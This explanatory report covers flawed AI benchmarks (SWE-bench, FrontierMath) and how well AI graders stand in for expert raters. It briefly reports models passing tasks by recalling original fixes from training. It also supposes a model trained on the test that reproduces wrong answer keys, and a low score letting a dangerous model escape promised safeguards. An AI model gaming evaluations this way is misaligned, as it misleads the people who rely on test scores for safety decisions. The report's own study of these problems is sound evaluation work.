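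If the 82 problems cannot be solved honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 83.6%. The best models were already within three points of that, which would explain why progress had slowed. A model can pass this ceiling without programming better if it remembers the original repair from its training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description does not specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release history.

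OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation.

### How people and AI divided the work on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, but its creators also collected them automatically from the history of existing software. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks are broken.

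The audit began with an automated filter, which went through the instructions for each task, the tests and the models' attempts. It flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two separate ways:

- AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and inspect the surrounding code, which helped them tell a truly vague instruction from one that a programmer could clear up by looking around. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
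- Five experienced software engineers examined each task. They first formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the original repair, and only then looked at the AI's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

The engineers were therefore stricter than the agents and their supervising researcher. The two reviews differed most over tests that are too lenient, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. One likely reason is that an overly strict test produces failed attempts that an agent can investigate. A lenient test produces only passes, so to notice the fault, a reviewer has to think of a wrong repair that nobody has submitted.

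Models can pass some "broken" tasks. If 30% of the tasks were unsolvable, no model could score 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks have lenient tests, which are easy to pass. But even without those, more than 23% of the tasks are broken by either review's count, so models must have passed some of these too, either by guessing what the tests required or by having seen the original fix.

The estimate of 30% also depends on the first filter. The engineers and agents saw only the tasks it had flagged, so they would have missed any broken task among the other 445. OpenAI could have checked for these with little extra work. If engineers had examined 60 unflagged tasks at random and found no faults, OpenAI could have been 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unflagged tasks were broken.

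An outside audit gives the result some support. The web post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a full audit of the benchmark, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. This figure leaves out lenient tests, so it is not far from OpenAI's. The auditor reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

### FrontierMath

Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems as test questions, unlike the programmers whose work supplied the SWE-bench tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, created the benchmark with funding from OpenAI. It had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and the 50 hardest in Tier 4. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the problems as "crafted and vetted by expert mathematicians".

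When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had a fatal ambiguity or a fault in the answer key or checking program. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*).

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch believed that most of the flags were right, but wanted people to check them thoroughly before it published new scores. A month later it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Together these made up 42% of the 350 problems, about four times the earlier estimate. The hardest tier was no worse than the others, with errors in 19 of its 50 problems.

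Epoch changed more problems than the AI-assisted review had flagged by May, either because that review was still going on or because the people checking its results found more errors themselves. Epoch doesn't say which in its notices, and it doesn't name the AI system or the human reviewers. There is good evidence that an AI-assisted review found many errors the original vetting had missed, but it doesn't show how much of the work the AI did.

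The correction also changes how to read Epoch's analysis from October 2025. Epoch had counted the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 that any model had solved even once in dozens of attempts. The total was 165 of 290, or 57%, and further attempts added little. Epoch guessed that the models of that time would never get beyond 70%, however often they tried. It attributed 10 of the missing 30 percentage points to errors in the benchmark and the other 20 to the limits of the models. About 43% of the problems in these tiers turned out to have errors. Some of those errors may not have changed the expected answer, but wrong answers in the key probably explain much more of the gap than Epoch thought.

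After the correction, models scored higher across the board and their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It is hard to say how much higher they scored. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consulting firm, compares two scores for GPT-5.5 on Tier 4, about 35% before the correction and 72.5% after, and attributes most of the rise to the corrected problems. This is barely possible. If two of the 50 problems were public and not counted, as now, 35% means about 17 solved problems. Epoch corrected 12 problems in Tier 4, so GPT-5.5 would have had to fail all 12 before the correction and solve all 12 afterwards to reach 29, which is roughly what 72.5% requires. It seems more likely that something else, such as the test settings, also changed.

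### Why hard questions attract wrong answers

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of what happened to the errors in a smaller project in Germany. Forty-nine mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with known answers, most of them during a three-day workshop. The organisers accepted a question into the benchmark only if at most three of five AI models answered it correctly.

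Many benchmarks need a rule like this, because a question that every model can answer does not help compare them. But the rule also tends to keep errors, since a question with a wrong answer key looks hard. Suppose mathematicians submit 100 questions, four of which have a wrong key. If the models solve half of the 96 sound questions and the organisers discard those, 52 questions remain, and the share with wrong keys rises from 4% to about 8%. If the models solve 84 of the sound questions, only 16 questions remain, and a quarter of those have wrong keys. The share of wrong keys therefore grows as the models improve, even though the experts make no more mistakes than before.

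The Leipzig organisers required each contributor to write out a full solution, which revealed several mistakes. All contributors could also see every question and the models' answers to it, and their discussions led to several corrections. After the workshop, an AI system reviewed every submission and flagged 16 possible problems, which the organisers raised with the contributors by email. The contributors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three.

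Testing stronger models revealed four more wrong answers in the key. In three cases the contributors changed their answer to GPT-5.5 Pro's. In the fourth they found that both their answer and the model's were wrong. The key is therefore worth checking when a strong model's answer differs from it, but the model's answer should not replace it without a check.

### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 10% of the answer keys are wrong. A system that always answers correctly scores about 90%, because it is marked wrong on the 100 questions with wrong keys. Its score could be slightly higher if a checking program accepted some of those correct answers by accident.

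A second system answers 3% of the questions wrongly. It gets 873 of the 900 sound questions right and scores 87.3%. The first system actually makes no mistakes and the second makes 30, but the test results show 100 and 127 mistakes respectively, so a buyer might well think the two are about equally reliable.

The ranking can also be wrong. A third system also gets 873 of the sound questions right, but it was trained on the test and reproduces 30 of the wrong reference answers. It scores 90.3%, more than the system that is always right, even though it gives more wrong answers than the second system.

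Adding more questions of the same quality doesn't correct for wrong keys. A longer test has a smaller margin of error, but that margin reflects only chance, and 10% of the keys are still wrong. Wrong keys can also change rankings, even though the ranking was similar on the two versions of FrontierMath. Rankings hold up when models' scores are far apart and the errors affect all the models about equally. When Stump and colleagues repeated their test in September 2026, the four best results were 91, 91, 90 and 88 out of 100, close enough that the four wrong answers the contributors had corrected by then could have changed the order.

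A wrong key can do the most harm when a score leads to a decision. In the medicines example, a hospital that requires 90% good answers could reject every chatbot that makes any mistakes. On tests of dangerous abilities, a score that is too low can make a dangerous model seem safer than it is. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for models that score 80% or more. A model that would score 88% with a correct key would score about 79% if a tenth of the answers in the key were wrong, and the developer would not apply the safeguards. OpenAI uses coding benchmarks in its decisions about risk, which was one of its reasons for examining SWE-bench.

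### Who found the errors, and who confirmed them

AI systems now find errors that expert review has missed. They did so in FrontierMath and in Leipzig, where mathematicians had written and checked the questions. AI played a smaller part in the February audit of SWE-bench Verified, where engineers found the faults by examining problems that a model had repeatedly failed.

People confirmed the errors in every case, but their roles varied. A second team did this for SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Pro, a researcher did it in one review and panels of engineers in the other. Epoch promised that people would review what the AI had flagged, but didn't say who. In Leipzig, the contributors ruled on their own questions, which was efficient because they knew the material best, but they also had to judge their own mistakes.

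None of this proves that AI is a better reviewer than an expert, because the later reviews had information that the original experts lacked, above all many attempts by strong models. Nobody has given new experts the same attempts and enough paid hours, without AI help, and counted the errors they find. The closest comparison is the SWE-bench Pro audit, in which engineers and agents examined the same 286 tasks and the engineers reported more faults. The audit doesn't settle whether the additional faults were real, since experts can also be wrong and often disagree.

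Using AI to look for errors makes better use of the experts' time. Finding an error in a research-level problem may mean solving the whole problem, which can take days. Confirming an error is often much quicker, because the reviewer knows which step to look at or can run a correct program that the tests reject. The Leipzig organisers had 16 flags to discuss with the contributors, far less work than a second expert review of every question. *Every benchmark is broken*, an essay that reports faulty tests in another coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench, recommends AI audits partly because the author's own audit was quick.

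Experts who review only the tasks the AI has flagged will not see the errors it missed. If the expert who wrote the key and the models make the same mistake, the models' answers match the wrong key and nothing looks suspicious. Experts would have to check a random sample of unflagged tasks to find such errors.

AI developers also have an interest in finding errors, because most of those described here made models look worse than they were, and a company gains from the removal of questions that its model fails. OpenAI published its reasons and examples for both audits, so outsiders can check some of its claims. It would be better still if the people who confirm the errors did not work for a company whose models take the test, and if they looked as hard for undeserved passes as for undeserved failures.

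After its second audit, OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced software developers write specifically for testing AI. Old code and its tests are easy to collect, but in the scikit-learn task, an author who knew that the test would judge other people's work could have mentioned the warning in the description or made the test accept any wording of it.

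## When can an AI grader stand in for an expert?

The hidden test in the scikit-learn task failed every repair whose warning was worded differently from the original. An AI grader could accept the same warning in other words, which is why testers use AI graders for free text. But an AI grader can also misinterpret an answer, so testers need to know how often its verdicts match an expert's.

A grader that has passed such a check can do most of the grading, but experts still have to label a sample of the answers. The number of labels the grader saves depends on its mistakes and on the system it grades. It usually saves fewer on a very good system than on a mediocre one.

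### How a grader reaches a verdict

A tester gives the grader a prompt with instructions, the question and the system's answer. The prompt often includes a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer, and sometimes a reference answer or the documents the system used. For a chatbot that advises on medicines, one criterion might be that the answer warns about bleeding when a patient on a blood thinner asks about ibuprofen. The grader returns a verdict, such as a pass or a score from 1 to 5, and can include an explanation.

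*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the answer under evaluation, C is the context the tester supplies and ŷ is the verdict. The grader can rely only on x, C and what it learned in training, unless it can also use tools to run checks.

The information a grader is given can matter more than which grader is used. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that received three passages about adding a second floor to a house and answered that they did not settle the cost. A grader that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, because the answer was fluent and suitably cautious. When the grader was also given the passages, it flagged the answer, because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

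The same researchers compared three graders, whose prices differed by a factor of up to 17, with and without the source material. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a grader flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing would score 0.5. The graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so even the worst grader with the source did far better than the best one without it. In another experiment, grading with only the most relevant 11% of the text found 98% as many errors as grading with the full text.

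Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the numerical bar they had set in advance, and most of the quantitative predictions they derived from a theory of regulation failed. But they directly measured the benefit of showing the source, so that result doesn't depend on the theory.

A grader can also contradict itself. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) calculated the probability that a grader would prefer one item of a pair to the other, and found that it lay between 0.2 and 0.8 for 43% of the pairs. If the grader judged such a pair twice, its two verdicts would differ at least 32% of the time. According to *Relative Bias* (2025), which summarises earlier research, a paraphrase or a change of formatting can alter a verdict too. Testers can have the grader judge each pair several times and take the majority verdict, which reduces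 the effect of chance but not of a consistent preference for the wrong answer.

### First the experts, then the grader

Testers check a grader against expert labels, each of which is one expert's verdict on one output. Because this check is only as good as the experts' agreement with each other, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, test the experts before they test the grader. They used this procedure to build graders that assess how chatbots report the news:

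1. Senior experts evaluate the same outputs and explain their reasoning in interviews. A small team turns the explanations into written standards with examples.
2. Other experts, most of whom did not help write the standards, apply them without seeing each other's labels. Their agreement must reach 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. If it falls short, the team revises the standards.
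3. A senior expert settles the remaining disagreements, so that each output has one final label.
4. Engineers adjust the grader until it reproduces the labels on one set of outputs. The standards no longer change at this stage, so nobody can bend them to suit the grader.
5. The grader labels a separate set of outputs that played no part in its development, and the team compares its labels with the experts'.

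The last step needs unseen cases because engineers can adjust a grader's instructions until it gets the familiar cases right, without making it any better at new ones.

Two experts reached an alpha of 0.83 on the type of source that a chatbot cited and 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral. The grader matched the final labels with F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.86 respectively (the example below explains this measure). The experts' alpha was only 0.65 on the direction of any political lean. Under their own rule, Goldfarb and colleagues needed to revise that standard before testing a grader on it. They report an F1 of 0.79 for it anyway, and say they are still improving the protocol.

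Two AI coding agents also built graders of source quality without any expert standards or labels. The expert-guided grader agreed much better with the experts about which sources were bad, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents' graders. The experts' contribution clearly helped, but the agents had only one round of revision, so the comparison doesn't show that more careful instructions from a non-expert would fail. When ranking whole responses by the quality of their sources, even the expert-guided grader had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts.

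All five researchers work for Forum AI, which builds such graders, and two also have university affiliations. They argue that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, and the same caution applies to Forum AI's evaluation of its own grader.

### What 86% agreement is worth

Suppose a pharmacist labels 100 of a chatbot's answers about medicines, and an AI grader then grades the same answers:

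| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist: good | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Pharmacist: bad | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

They agree on 54 + 32 = 86 answers. Some of this agreement would occur even if the grader ignored the answers and handed out its 62 passes at random. It would then pass 62% of the 60 good answers and fail 38% of the 40 bad ones, which gives 37.2 + 15.2 = 52.4 agreements on average. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the grader covers:

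κ = (0.86 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) ≈ 0.71

Kappa is useful because even a worthless grader can have high raw agreement. If the pharmacist passes 95 of 100 answers and the grader passes all 100, they agree 95% of the time, but the grader's kappa is 0.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the answers the grader passes that are good, here 54 of 62. Recall is the share of the good answers that the grader passes, here 54 of 60. These give an F1 of about 0.89. Goldfarb and colleagues accept a grader with an F1 above 0.70, and their only justification is that this "indicates moderate agreement for most everyday tasks".

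That threshold is too easy to reach. If 60 of 100 answers are good, a grader that passes all of them has a precision of 60% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 0.75. Goldfarb and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their main results, because they calculate F1 separately for each label and average the results, weighted by how common each label is. The same grader scores 0 on the bad answers, so its weighted average is 0.45. But if 80 of the 100 answers were good, this useless grader would score 0.71 even on the weighted average.

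A grader can also meet the threshold legitimately and still be poor. If it passes 42 of the 60 good answers and 12 of the 40 bad ones, it misgrades 30 of the 100 and has a kappa of about 0.39, yet its weighted F1 is just above 0.70. A hospital could hardly rely on a grader that passes 30% of the bad advice.

For medical advice, it would be better to set separate limits on the share of bad answers the grader passes and the share of good ones it fails, since the two mistakes do different harm. Testers could also require the grader to agree with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. Goldfarb and colleagues apply this standard, using alpha, while they develop a grader, but they report F1 for the final test, so readers can't make the same comparison there.

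### An AI grader and 47 business experts

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI grader with experts on work that has no single right answer. For the study, 47 professionals wrote 413 tasks based on cases from their own careers in European business. Six leading models answered the tasks, and two experts independently graded every answer without knowing which model had written it. The experts scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five general qualities, completed a task-specific checklist, and ranked the six answers. This took each expert about five hours per task, for a total of more than 4,000 hours.

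DeepSeek v4-Pro, which was not one of the six models, then did the same grading. Arnal and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The AI grader agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other. The average tau was 0.47 between the grader and an individual expert, and 0.34 between two experts who ranked the same six answers. The rankings derived from the scores and checklists showed the same pattern.

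Its scores were less faithful than its rankings:

| Model | Experts' average score | AI grader's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 |

The grader ranked all six models in the same order as the experts, but it overrated the best and underrated the worst. Its averages span 1.8 points, compared with 1.1 for the experts. This difference matters if a score has to meet a fixed standard. Arnal and colleagues count a task as solved only if the score is at least 3 and the answer meets at least 60% of the checklist. The experts gave Mistral Large an average score above 3, but the AI grader gave it an average below 3.

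Arnal and colleagues think the grader's high correlation with the experts is an artefact of its wider spread of scores. This explanation is incomplete, because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching the scores doesn't change. It seems just as likely that a single grader applies one standard throughout, whereas each expert's personal preferences lower the agreement between experts.

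They conclude that human evaluation remains unmatched for such tasks. Their results support this for absolute scores but not for ranking, since the AI grader put the models in the same order as the experts did. The grader's scores might also be easy to correct. A straight line that converts its averages for the top and bottom models into the experts' averages predicts the experts' averages for the other four models to within 0.16 points. Experts would still have to supply the scores needed to draw that line.

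The study tested only one AI grader, and the choice of tasks may have influenced the result. A task entered the benchmark only if another AI grader judged that a model's answer met at most 60% of the checklist, and task writers rewrote their tasks about 30 times on average to meet this limit. This rule favours tasks on which AI graders are strict, which may help explain why DeepSeek's checklist results were lower than the experts' for all six models.

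### Order, length and family

A grader's mistakes do more damage when they favour one system over another. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measured three such biases in early models. Its figures are now only of historical interest, but testers can still use its methods.

- **Order.** Each grader compared two similar answers and then saw them again in reverse order. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for only 23.8%, mostly because the graders favoured whichever answer came first. This was a hard test, since even people could not always tell the answers apart.
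- **Length.** The researchers took 23 answers that contained a list and added a rephrased copy of the list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%.
- **Own model family.** Compared with human graders, GPT-4 raised its own win rate by 10% and Claude-v1 by 25%, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to show that models really prefer their own answers.

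Testers can easily correct for the bias towards one position by having the grader compare each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the same system wins both times. Length bias is harder to correct, because a longer answer may be better if it includes a warning that the shorter one lacks. Testers can check for this bias by padding some answers, as Zheng and colleagues did, and seeing whether the scores go up. To prevent a grader from favouring models related to it, they can choose a grader from a developer whose systems are not in the test, as Arnal and colleagues did with DeepSeek.

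Despite these biases, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. A grader with high average agreement can therefore still have a bias that decides a close comparison.

### Correcting the pass rate

In the pharmacist's example, the grader passes 62% of the answers, although only 60% are good. The gap is only two points because the eight undeserved passes and six undeserved fails almost cancel out. If all 14 mistakes had been undeserved passes, agreement would still have been 86%, but the pass rate would have been 74%.

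Testers can correct the pass rate if they know how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. Let p be the true share of good answers, s the share of good answers that the grader passes, and f the share of bad answers that it passes. In the example, s = 54/60 = 0.9 and f = 8/40 = 0.2. The observed pass rate q consists of deserved and undeserved passes:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

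p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With q = 0.62, this gives 0.42/0.70 = 0.60, the true share. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relationship to estimate how often a system fails.

Imperfect graders also make systems look more alike than they are. Suppose the grader passes 76% of the answers from an improved version of the chatbot. The formula gives a corrected pass rate of 0.56/0.70 = 80%, so the chatbot has improved by 20 percentage points, not the 14 that the raw pass rates suggest.

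This correction assumes that s and f are the same for both versions. The biases described above are one reason they may differ. Suppose a rival chatbot also gives 60% good answers, but its bad answers are long and persuasive, so the grader passes 40% of them. Its raw pass rate is 70%, eight points above that of the equally good original. Correcting it with the old value of f increases the error, because the formula returns 71%. Testers therefore need new expert labels for each system they compare.

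If testers estimate s and f from 300 randomly chosen answers that experts have labelled, the corrected rate has a 95% margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points, however many other answers the grader marks. If they ignored the grader and counted how many of the 300 answers the experts passed, the margin would be about 5.5 points. With this grader, the formula therefore doesn't reduce the number of expert labels needed unless testers already know s and f from earlier work.

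Shen and colleagues reduce the problem by estimating the failure rate together with the grader's two error rates, which they keep within a range that is plausible given the expert labels. This makes the estimate slightly biased but reduces its random variation. In their tests, a version that also separates the grader's confident verdicts from its unsure ones had up to 30% less squared error than the best alternative, and the gains were largest when expert labels were scarce.

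### A few expert labels and many AI verdicts

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the expert labels. It starts with the pass rate the AI grader gives a large set of answers, then uses the labels to estimate the error in that rate.

Suppose an AI grader passes 62% of 10,000 answers. Experts and the grader both grade another 300, chosen at random. The experts pass 180 and the grader passes 186, so the grader's pass rate is two percentage points too high. Subtracting those two points from 62% gives an estimate that experts would pass 60% of the 10,000 answers.

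The first number has very little random variation because the set is so large. The second varies less than the labels do, because the grader and the expert agree on 86% of the answers. As a result, the 300 labels give an estimate as precise as about 515 labels would without the grader. Giving the grader's contribution a weight based on how well its grades track the experts' (about 0.71 in this case) raises that equivalent to about 600 labels. The margin of error is then 3.9 percentage points, down from 5.5 with the 300 labels alone.

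How much testers can gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts' when a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. At best, the grader multiplies the value of each label by 1/(1 − ρ²). For pass-or-fail verdicts,

ρ² = p(1 − p)(s − f)² / (q(1 − q))

In the example this is 0.24 × 0.49 / 0.2356, or about 0.50, which gives a factor of 2. More AI verdicts cannot raise this factor. Even with a million of them, the margin of error would still be about 3.9 points, because the experts have checked only 300.

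Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no other method can do better when experts label a random sample, the experts and the AI grader both give pass-or-fail verdicts, and the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be with a given amount of data. The result does not apply to the method of Shen and colleagues because that method allows some bias.

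### Why the saving is small for the best systems

The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues applies to a grader no more accurate than the system it grades. If the grader agrees with the experts at least half of the time, but no more often than the system gives good answers, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is then at most 2, so the grader can replace at most half of the expert labels.

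The proof sets a limit on how useful a grader can be if it makes at least as many mistakes as the system. It holds the agreement fixed and varies how the grader's mistakes are split between good and bad answers. The correlation is highest at one of two extremes. If the grader passes every bad answer, ρ² cannot exceed 1/9. If it catches every bad answer and makes all its mistakes on good ones, ρ² can approach 1/2 but not exceed it.

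An example shows why the limit is a half. If a chatbot gives 95 good answers out of 100, a grader that is no more accurate than the chatbot makes at least five mistakes in grading them. At best, it marks all five bad answers as bad, along with five good ones. Half of the answers it rejects are then good, and an expert is still needed to tell which. In this case ρ² is 0.47, and each expert label gives as much information as 1.9 would without the grader.

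Real graders also miss some bad answers, which lowers the saving. Suppose the grader from the pharmacist's example keeps its error rates, s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, but the chatbot improves until 90% of its answers are good. The grader's agreement with the pharmacist rises from 86% to 89%, but the grader becomes less useful because ρ² falls from 0.50 to 0.31. With the grader, 300 of the pharmacist's labels now give an estimate only as precise as about 440 would give without it.

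Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on three existing benchmarks with models from 2023 and 2024. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the factor stayed below 2 almost everywhere, often well below. The exception was when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Newer models would give different numbers, but the theorem holds for any model that meets its assumptions.

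Using a weaker grader without any correction may reverse a ranking. Suppose the grader's own answers serve as the key for 100 yes-or-no questions, and 80 of those answers are right. System A gets the same 80 questions right and 5 more, while system B gets those 80 right and 15 more. Because each question has only one wrong answer, a system that is wrong on the same question as the grader matches the key and gets a point. A therefore gets 15 points for wrong answers and scores 95, while B gets only 5 such points and scores 85, although B is better.

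An AI grader's mistakes can distort a ranking when they depend on which system it is grading. Random mistakes do much less harm, provided the test is large. In an experiment by Dorner and colleagues, a simulated grader gave the right label only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, but it still ranked the models almost perfectly.

### Ways around the limit

The theorem does not apply when the grader is right more often than the system, which can easily happen on hard tests. In the original example, the grader agrees with the pharmacist on 86% of the answers and the chatbot gets only 60% right, so the factor of 2 matches the theorem's limit only by coincidence. For such cases, Dorner and colleagues show that if the grader makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, the factor is at most 2/ε. Here ε is 14/40 = 0.35, so the factor could be as high as 5.7.

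To benefit from this, testers need a grader whose verdicts correlate more closely with the experts'. If the grader failed only two of the 60 good answers and passed two of the 40 bad ones, ρ² would be 0.84, and 300 expert labels would give as precise an estimate as almost 1,900 would without the grader.

A reference answer can help an AI grader stand in for an expert, because checking an answer against a reference is often easier than solving the problem. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. It accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 cases with the standard prompt, in 6 when it first reasoned step by step, and in 3 when it had a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems on its own but was misled by the answers it had to grade.

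References work less well when many answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped on questions with a single answer. But for news summaries, giving the grader a correct reference summary along with the original article removed 82% of the precision the article had added. A grader may treat a point as wrong just because the reference leaves it out. An expert also has to write the reference, and any mistake in it affects every grade. Still, one reference can be used to grade every system that takes the test, while an expert label applies to a single output.

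Tools can have a similar effect. A grader that runs a program doesn't have to predict what the program will do, so it may judge code more accurately than the tested system writes it. The theorem still applies to such a grader unless its verdicts are more accurate, and testers again need expert labels to establish that.

Dorner and colleagues tried two other approaches, with modest results. They let the grader give a probability instead of a pass or fail, which always helped, but the factor stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. They also analysed the 57 subjects of MMLU separately, in case a grader that was weaker overall was stronger in some of them. The factor stayed below 2 in every subject when GPT-4 graded two stronger models, and exceeded 2 in only six subjects even when Claude graded the weaker GPT-4.

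The most direct way to reduce the need for expert labels is to use an AI grader that is stronger than the system being tested. A hospital that wants a small, cheap chatbot can have a leading model grade it, and may then need far fewer expert labels. The developer of the leading model has no stronger model to use, so it must either pay for more of the experts' time or rely on tasks that are easier to grade than to do.

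## How reliable are the experts themselves?

Paying for more of the experts' time improves a test only if their verdicts are reliable. The eight clinicians who graded Med-Pal's answers agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Testers therefore measure how well experts agree, but a low figure doesn't explain why they disagree.

### Measuring agreement in a panel

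Cohen's kappa compares two raters. For larger panels, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also works when not every rater has graded every answer:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the share of verdict pairs that differ when both verdicts are on the same answer. D_e is the share that would differ if the same verdicts were assigned to the answers at random. The scale is the same as for kappa, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

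Suppose three pharmacists each pass or fail ten of a chatbot's answers. They are unanimous on six and split two to one on the other four. Each unanimous answer gives three agreeing pairs and each split answer gives one, so 22 of the 30 pairs agree (73.3%) and the observed disagreement, D_o, is 0.267. If 18 of the 30 verdicts are passes, the probability that two verdicts picked at random differ is 2 × 18 × 12 / (30 × 29), or 0.497. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.267/0.497, or about 0.46, well below the 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues require before they test an AI grader.

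For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest)

V_raters is the variation from some raters being stricter than others, and V_rest is everything else, such as one rater's liking for a particular answer. A second version leaves out V_raters. If one psychiatrist ranks the answers as her colleague does but always scores them one point lower, the second version equals 1 and the first does not. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) therefore measures consistency, absolute agreement and leniency separately when it compares AI graders with clinicians.

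The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If they differ a lot (V_answers = 4) and the other two terms add up to 1, the ICC is 0.8. If the same raters work just as carefully on answers of similar quality (V_answers = 0.25), the ICC falls to 0.2.

### When the outputs are too similar

The second case helps explain a surprising result from cancer research. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models to find a set of genes that predicts whether patients with a common form of lung cancer will respond to immunotherapy. The models produced 21 analyses, and for 12 of these they had access to a package of instructions and tools for medical research. Two experts scored all 21 on seven-point scales without knowing how the models had produced them.

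The experts' ICC for overall quality was −0.15. The ICC estimates a share of variation, which can't be negative, but the estimate can fall below zero when the outputs differ little, because researchers calculate it by subtracting the raters' disagreement from the variation between outputs.

The two experts' scores for the same output differed by only 0.67 points on average, but the experts didn't agree on which outputs were better. The outputs produced with the package averaged 5.50 and the others 5.11, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.04 to 0.90. The package may have helped, but this test can't show that it did. Yao and colleagues, who work for AIPOCH, the company behind the package, reported the poor agreement openly and called for larger studies.

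Raters who agree only moderately can still give a clear result if the difference is large. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters scored simulated consultations by an AI system and by human audiologists, with two raters per consultation. A single rater's scores were only moderately reliable, but each of the four gave the AI a higher average score, by between 0.64 and 2.34 points. When the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI got the higher score in 107 of 115 pairs. The raters might still share a bias, for example towards thorough answers, and no measure of agreement would reveal it.

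### Three reasons for the same disagreement

Different patterns of disagreement could have produced the three pharmacists' alpha of 0.46. For example, the four disputed answers might all be replies to patients on a blood thinner who ask about ibuprofen.

The pharmacists may disagree because the grading rule is vague. It requires a warning about bleeding, and the disputed answers say that the two medicines "may not mix well". Two pharmacists count this as a warning and one doesn't. The testers should rewrite the rule and have the answers graded again. Adding more pharmacists would only show which reading of the rule is more popular.

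Alternatively, the raters may have been careless. In that case, the answers include the warning in the last line, but each time one tired pharmacist overlooked it. Adding raters does help here, as would shorter sessions. If each pharmacist independently misgrades 10% of the answers, the majority verdict of three is wrong for only 2.8% of them.

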